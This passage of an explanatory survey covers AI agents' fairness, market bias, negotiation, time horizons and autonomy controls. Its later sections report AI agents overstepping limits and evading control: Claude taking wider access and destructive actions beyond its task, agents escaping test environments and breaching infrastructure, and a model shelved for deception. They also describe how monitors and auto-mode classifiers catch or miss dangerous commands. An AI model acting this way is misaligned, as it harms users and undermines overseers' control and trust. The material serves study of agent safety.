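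Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, propose a way to protect smaller groups. For each group, they calculate the average probability that the reward model gives to the answers its members preferred. In the example, this is 69% for people who walk easily and 31% for those who need help. Training then minimises the usual loss $L$ plus a penalty for the gap $C$ between groups:

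$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \lambda\, C(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ rises for as long as the gap exceeds a chosen limit.

If the reward model has no information about which group a user belongs to, the only way to close the gap completely is to give both connections the same reward. Both groups then score 50%, which raises the minority's score and lowers the majority's. If the model has that information, it can give a higher reward to a different connection for each group, and both score 82%. The method works with or without group information, but in this example it can serve both groups well only with it.

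The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences that also records their backgrounds, and used them to choose answers to BBQ questions. On questions without enough information to answer, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Across these models and three versions of the penalty, accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points and sometimes rose.

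These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the comparison was with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without the penalty. The reported scores also come from selecting answers, not from models trained with RL. Choi and colleagues offer a proof that a fairer reward leads to a model at least as fair, apart from a small error, but this doesn't replace testing a trained agent.

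### Scoring the reasoning for fairness

A reward model can also reduce bias without any change to the model that makes the decision. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model reason through a question many times and take the majority answer. If most of the attempts rely on the same stereotype, however, the majority will be biased too. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to score each step of the reasoning for fairness. Attempts with higher average scores then get more weight in the vote:

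$$w_k \propto e^{r_k/\tau}$$

where $r_k$ is the average score of attempt $k$ and $\tau$ controls how much fairness counts. Suppose that three attempts reject an applicant and each scores 0.5, while a fourth recommends an interview and scores 0.9. With $\tau = 0.2$, the fourth attempt has 7.4 times the weight of each of the others, so the applicant gets the interview.

In predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, the method cut the gap in false alarms between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without losing accuracy. In screening job candidates, it narrowed gender gaps by more than 20%. The main drawback is the amount of computing required, since the model has to reason through each case many times. The scores also depend on the accuracy of their training labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased. In a sample of 100, it agreed with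 human reviewers 75% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

### The same applicants rejected everywhere

An applicant whom one biased employer turns away can try another, but this helps less if both employers use models with the same bias. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least nine reject a given applicant is 1.1%. If all ten follow the same model, the chance is 50%.

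Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for this effect in open models from ten providers. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, but kept that applicant's qualifications the same.

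Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. It also made them less likely to choose an older applicant, by 3.6 percentage points on average, and this likelihood fell in eight of the ten models. There was no such consistent change for race or gender, and the models tended to slightly favour Black and female applicants.

The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Most of the increase came from greater agreement among the models about qualifications, not from a shared bias. But older applicants were excluded more often than younger ones (20.1% versus 14.5%).

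These percentages don't predict how many people would be shut out of a real job market, where an applicant faces different rivals for each job. They also depend heavily on the set-up. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the exclusion rates after post-training ranged from 47% to 55% across the groups, up from less than 1% before. In both versions, older applicants did worse.

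Evidence of repeated rejection also comes from real hiring. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications screened by an AI tool. The researchers found bias against Black and Asian candidates, and in some cases the tool rejected a candidate from several jobs more often than separate assessments would predict. According to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, 156 employers shared 42 models. The data predate the boom in AI hiring that followed ChatGPT, so they show the danger of shared screening software but not how today's agents behave.

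### What reinforcement learning itself changes

Bone and colleagues used Olmo's published checkpoints to separate the effects of each stage of post-training. Before post-training, Olmo was 5.1 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant. The gap grew to 10.1 points after the model was trained to imitate example answers, then fell to 9.4 after preference training and 9.3 after RL with verifiable rewards. The imitation stage also brought the largest improvement in judging qualifications. In this one model, the age bias was present before RL, and RL left it almost unchanged.

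RL can also affect which language a model reasons in, and therefore who can check its work. DeepSeek's experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, sometimes mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the language more consistent but slightly reduced performance.

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't always cause such a drift. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, studied models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Before any extra training, none of 1,000 reasoning records was in Greek, even when the question was. After the models had trained on Greek examples, about 98% of their reasoning was in the language of the question. Further RL that rewarded accuracy but not language left the share at 98.2%. A Greek user could now follow the reasoning, but Greek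 takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so the same token limit still leaves less room to reason.

There is little direct evidence on whether RL for tool use makes an agent treat groups differently. Olmo used no tools in the hiring test, and the ReAct agents in the hiring game had no extra RL. The studies of search agents trained with RL measured their responses to harmful requests, not their treatment of different groups. A developer could test for this effect by saving an agent before and after RL and having both versions use their tools to shortlist the same applicants, with only the names or graduation years changed. The risk is plausible because a reward that counts only completed tasks does not reward equal treatment.

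## Which sellers and buyers gain when agents choose (2025–2026)

Companies compete to be chosen by agents, much as job applicants do. If the flight agent needs a weather forecast for Boston, several services can supply one. Many charge for every request, and only the service that the agent calls earns money. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that some services got up to ten times as many calls as others that did the same job. At equal prices, they would earn up to ten times as much.

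The sums on one marketplace, RapidAPI, are still modest. It handles over 9 billion requests a month and recommends charging at least $0.00003 for each. At that minimum, its developers would earn a total of about $270,000 a month, and nobody knows how much of this traffic comes from agents. But many agents run on the same few models, so one model's tendency to favour certain services can affect a whole market. Five of the seven models that Blankenstein and colleagues tested also tended to favour the same services. A provider that one model rarely chooses may therefore be rarely chosen by others, like the job applicants whom nearly all of ten models rejected.

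### How far choices are from an equal split

The researchers assembled 10 groups of five services from RapidAPI. All five in a group did the same job, such as translating text or forecasting the weather. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could answer, and the researchers removed those that favoured one provider. Each model received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service appeared once in every position. The measure of bias is

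$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of services and $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to service $i$. Suppose that five services get 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%. An equal share is 20%, so the first service is 40 points above it and each of the others is 10 points below. These differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is 0.4, which means that 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. With five services the score can't exceed 0.8. A model that chose at random would still score about 0.04 over 500 choices, through chance alone.

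Blankenstein and colleagues calculated this separately for services and for positions in the list. A model that always picks the first service listed scores 0.8 for position and 0 for services, because each service comes first equally often. A model that always picks the same service gets the opposite scores.

| Model | Service | Position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
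| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Shuffling the list gives every provider an equal share of the good positions, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for one company, which needs a different remedy. Models relied more on position when no service stood out.

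A service's description strongly influenced whether a model chose it. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services, the two also swapped popularity in one group, but almost nothing changed in another. Models tended to prefer descriptions that resembled the request, but this similarity and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity. Replacing the descriptions with random text made the choices less equal, so hiding information isn't a remedy.

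Familiarity from training also affects which service an agent chooses. After further training on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service, Qwen3-8B chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below an equal share.

In their remedy, a small model lists the tools that can do the job, and software picks one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the average bias from 0.38 to 0.09. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. If it regularly omits the same provider, that provider still loses business.

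### When equal shares are the wrong goal

Equal shares are fair only if the services are equally good. The researchers checked that every service in a group could answer the requests, but not that all were equally fast, accurate or cheap. If one weather service gives a usable answer 99% of the time and another 90%, choosing between them at random gives the second company an equal share but raises the traveller's risk of a failed request from 1% to 5.5%.

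In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web in response to 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and allowed for differences in quality. When two results from different sites met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, every model still preferred some sites to others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

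The researchers then compared pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the agent selected just one of the two. If the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent selected the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects). With the sites reversed, it did so only 2% of the time. When the model had no clear preference for or against either site, the figure was 19%. The bias therefore harms users as well as sellers.

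A site's name can be useful information, since a search result may not mention that a shop delivers reliably or accepts returns. When a listing gave no price, some agents reasoned that a favoured shop usually had low prices. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop's product 94% of the time, so the missing price explains little of its preference.

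A model's preference for one seller can begin with a real difference in quality. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products labelled with the names of invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half the examples, the models showed no preference. This balanced training also nearly removed an existing preference for Amazon.

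A developer needs evidence of each service's price, speed and accuracy to tell which offers deserve an equal chance, and the seller's description may not provide it.

### Praise and popularity

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested how sellers' praise of their own tools affects agents' choices. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of tools from a registry, a directory in which providers write their own descriptions. Adding four kinds of praise, with phrases such as "a world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a forecast, helped no more than a single superlative. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's.

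Blankenstein and colleagues found little connection between promotional words and popularity, but they compared existing services that also differed in many other ways. Wang changed only the praise, so Wang's results are stronger evidence that praise itself affects the choice. They are provisional because independent raters have not yet confirmed that the phrases contain no factual claims.

Praise also led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. One task was to email 120 people, and one of the tools could reach only three. Across four tasks with numerical limits, GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. But neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, with or without praise. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

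Every provider has a reason to add praise to its descriptions if praise wins business from the others. If they all do, their shares become equal again and the descriptions are less useful. Wang therefore recommends that registries hide sales text from agents, show limits in standard fields and randomise the order of tools. Registries would also have to verify those fields, or providers could exaggerate there instead.

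Larger models can also be persuaded. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, gave four models shopping tasks in which one product met every requirement and the alternatives each missed one. Falsely claiming that one of the alternatives had high sales lowered the share of correct choices by at least 18.5 percentage points for every model. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.5% to 71.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 86.5% to 62.5%. Sales wording such as "Flash Sale" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86% to 68% but barely affected the other three.

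The effect of persuasion depends on how close the options are in quality. In a hiring test with GPT-4o, a false recommendation lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% when the weaker candidates missed one of three criteria. When they missed two, accuracy didn't fall. Persuasion therefore matters most in competitive markets, where many offers are nearly as good as the best one.

Warnings are an unreliable defence. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to guard against bias, popularity claims lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5. Wang warned five models that some tools came from commercial partners, but the warning affected only one of them. A "Sponsored" label worked better, lowering the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five.

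A seller can't assume that what works with one model will work with another. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that shopping agents differ widely in how much weight they give price, ratings and reviews, and in which positions they favour. It suggests public dashboards that show how each model chooses, so that buyers can compare agents and regulators can monitor them.

### Taking the first offer

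In many markets, agents will also receive offers from other agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. Every model chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, which gives a business more reason to invest in fast replies than in better food or lower prices.

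Another experiment suggests that this habit can hurt customers as well as slower sellers. Bansal and colleagues measured each customer's benefit as the value of getting what they wanted minus the price they paid. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. The researchers suspect that longer lists led to more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents then accepted.

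A marketplace could hold all offers for a few minutes and show them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, but the agent would still have to compare the offers properly.

### When one side has the stronger agent

The choice of model also affects how well an agent protects its user. In the same market, two small open models paid more to businesses that had invented awards or reviews, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

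Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much money a buyer or seller loses by bargaining through a weaker agent in simulated sales of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Compared with the average price when the strong model DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, buyers with one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. Expensive homes dominate these averages, which cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal.

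Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was worse for buyers with small budgets, who can least afford it. Buyers with large budgets were also at a disadvantage, because their agents bargained less and sometimes revealed how much they could spend.

Between firms, a weak agent can reduce what both sides gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over supply contracts and compared them with perfectly rational negotiators. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but needed an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory. They achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain before counting the cost of delay, but only 66.2% after. How advanced the model was significantly affected all these outcomes. The figures don't show which firm gained more.

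Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the difference with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without further instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the market's four versions, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one version, an all-Opus market, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which one until they had completed a survey.

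For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences for items with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

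People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They had seen both results side by side, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one price. People may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. All were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the results may differ in a market with more at stake.

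### Who can pay for a better agent

Project Deal assigned the stronger agents at random. In an ordinary market, access to them could depend on price, and Anthropic asks whether this would reinforce existing economic inequality. Zhu and colleagues describe how that might happen if consumers bargain using small models on their phones while large merchants use powerful models in data centres. Neither experiment measured who buys access to the strongest agents, so this is a plausible risk that has not yet been observed.

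The results suggest that sellers with many sales and buyers who make frequent or large purchases would gain most from paying for a stronger agent. Suppose it costs $20 more a month. A person who saved $2.45 per purchase would have to buy nine things a month to save more than the extra cost. A shop that earned $2.68 more on each of 1,000 sales would gain $2,680. A single large purchase could also cover the extra cost, since a 2% saving on a $30,000 car is $600. People who make few, small purchases have the least reason to pay, and would then face sellers who have paid for stronger agents.

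If both buyer and seller upgraded to the stronger agent, the two price effects in Project Deal would nearly cancel out. Each would pay more for its agent, and the sale price would barely change. But if only one side upgraded, the other would get a worse price. The survey suggests that many people with the weaker agent wouldn't know they were losing, and so would have no reason to switch.

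## How long agents work alone, and who sets the limits (2025–2026)

A stronger agent can get its user a better price and handle longer tasks without supervision. The best-known measure of how long those tasks can be is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 it was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. That is almost five doublings in 20 months. They estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

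### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
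2. An agent makes six attempts at each task. Software and human reviewers check the attempts for reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and $\beta$ is 0.7. The curve predicts that it will complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability should therefore think of it as a half-hour agent.

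A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who knew the code would need less time. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

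A model's chance of success varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to faster people, which could also change the doubling time.

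Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

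### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Agents are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

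OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents perform in the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

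Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that in September 2026 the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

The estimate of 26.7 hours is probably much too high. Naam extrapolated it from a general index of AI capability, and two months later METR's longest measured horizon was 27 hours at only 50% success. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of that, as in the example above, the gap would still be about 34-fold. Some tasks at OpenAI may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse. But a large gap is to be expected when agents move from tidy tasks to messy ones, and a manager deciding what to delegate should give more weight to the figures from real work.

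### What each ingredient contributes

An agent's score measures the model and its harness together. To measure one part's contribution, a researcher has to change that part and keep the rest the same. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, allows this comparison for memory within a task. Its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each move. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages.

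ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for a later model, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard harness in these tests lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
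| GPT-6 Astra, low effort, semi-private games | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Better memory added 36 points for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The gain was probably smaller at maximum effort because a model that thinks longer before each move can rebuild more of what it has lost. The memory settings also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from $26,000 to about $17,000.

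The choice of model also affects the score. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a larger difference than memory made for either model at maximum effort.

These results show little about how much tools help. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners. But it had scored 99.9% in its best run without tools, so they could hardly have raised the score. An agent can't do some other tasks, such as booking a flight, without tools.

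The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. A fair test compares the same model before and after RL, with the same tools and memory. Researchers can run this test with small open models, as in the Search-R1 experiments, but leading developers rarely release a version from before RL. A new model may also differ from the last one in size, training data and harness, so researchers can't credit the gap to RL alone.

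Public data offer only indirect evidence. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a test without outside tools, though it had little earlier data for comparison. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the faster growth in horizons to the rising share of computing power used for RL. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL uses a large part of that computing power. As of November 2026, horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, the same pace as when the post appeared.

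The contributions of memory, reinforcement learning and tool use may not simply add together. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in context, so a harness that deletes it makes them work in conditions they weren't trained for. Some of the apparent benefit of memory therefore comes from matching the harness to the training.

### What users allow

Agents could work alone for longer than most users let them. In the longest-running sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uninterrupted work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The increase was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have caused jumps, so users were probably also giving the agent more freedom.

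Users let Claude Code act without approval more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports from the same research that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some have moved from approving each step to supervising the work in general.

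According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval prompts switched off, and users who keep the prompts approve 97% of requests to take an action. When Claude presents a whole plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but users evidently examine one plan more closely than dozens of separate commands.

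To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each tool call, blocked 89% of the same commands.

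The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers in a practice environment may be less careful than developers protecting their own files, although these testers knew they were being evaluated. The study also comes from the company that sells the product. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

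On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Users can choose another mode, and a company's administrator can set one for everybody, but for most people the developer's default now determines which actions need a human. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

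### When agents go beyond their task

Some of the overreach that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic happened during ordinary work. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. In a long session, it also tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In each case, Claude was trying to finish a task and took more access, or a wider action, than the user had allowed, without an attacker or a hostile goal being involved.

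Such problems grow as tasks get longer, because a series of permitted steps can lead to an outcome nobody approved. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after such incidents. It turned the failures into tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. Better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

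OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. On 19 July, for example, a model breached OpenAI's own infrastructure during an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI published a brief report on the breach, linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

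These escapes matter to anyone who relies on permissions. Breaking into things is part of the task in an evaluation such as ExploitGym, but the agents went past limits that were supposed to hold. The escapes don't show how often an agent would do the same in ordinary work.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Testing stopped the release of GPT-6.1, but OpenAI itself wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.

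Agents that knew more about danger would not necessarily avoid such behaviour. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, from August 2025, asked agents whether certain actions were risky, then gave them tasks where they could take those actions. The agents passed over 98% of the knowledge questions but avoided the risky action in fewer than 26% of the tasks. They were also worse at spotting a risk in a record of an agent's work than when asked about it directly. A separate verifier, which described each proposed action in general terms before judging it, reduced risky actions by about 55%. As with auto mode, the check worked better when something other than the acting agent performed it.

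### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without human limits. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported about 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by comparing warning systems. This position is attractive because nobody has to predict how an agent will fail. A person who can still stop the agent has some protection even against failures that no test has covered, and the escapes of 2026 give reason to take such failures seriously.

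People can have formal control over an agent without exercising much of it, as when a user approves 97% of requests and catches about one dangerous command in seven. Mitchell's argument still holds if people control the plan, the budget, access to private data, and any action that can't be undone. It is a much weaker argument for requiring approval before every command.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. In their view, the right level depends on the task, so developers needn't choose between weak agents and uncontrolled ones. They also propose certificates that state how autonomously an agent may act, which would give a customer or a regulator something to check. The Claude Code figures support separating autonomy from capability, because the time an agent spent working alone rose without matching jumps in capability.

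An agent that is good at getting around limits can do things it has no permission to do, as the agents that left their test environments did. A developer can choose a low level of autonomy, but the choice only holds if the software enforces it, and more capable agents need stronger enforcement.

Supporters of wide deployment with testing and monitoring can point out that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than human approval did, and that it keeps improving as testers find its weaknesses. After Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Real-world use also exposes failures that laboratory tests would not produce, as it did with the model OpenAI paused. Forbidding autonomy would mean giving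 up both that evidence and the work agents do. In companies that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more productive to begin with.

This case depends on the monitoring being as good as the developers think. Anthropic's risk report held that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an outside organization, reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence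 suggested.

Both accounts describe the same level of risk in July, but they lead to different policies. A developer can allow more autonomy as models improve if safeguards keep the risk low. But if the risk is low because models have limited capability, improvement removes that protection, and with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, developers have little time to replace it. METR's explanation, limited capability, is safer to plan around because METR had seen evidence the public hadn't and still could not attribute the low risk to safeguards.

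Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.
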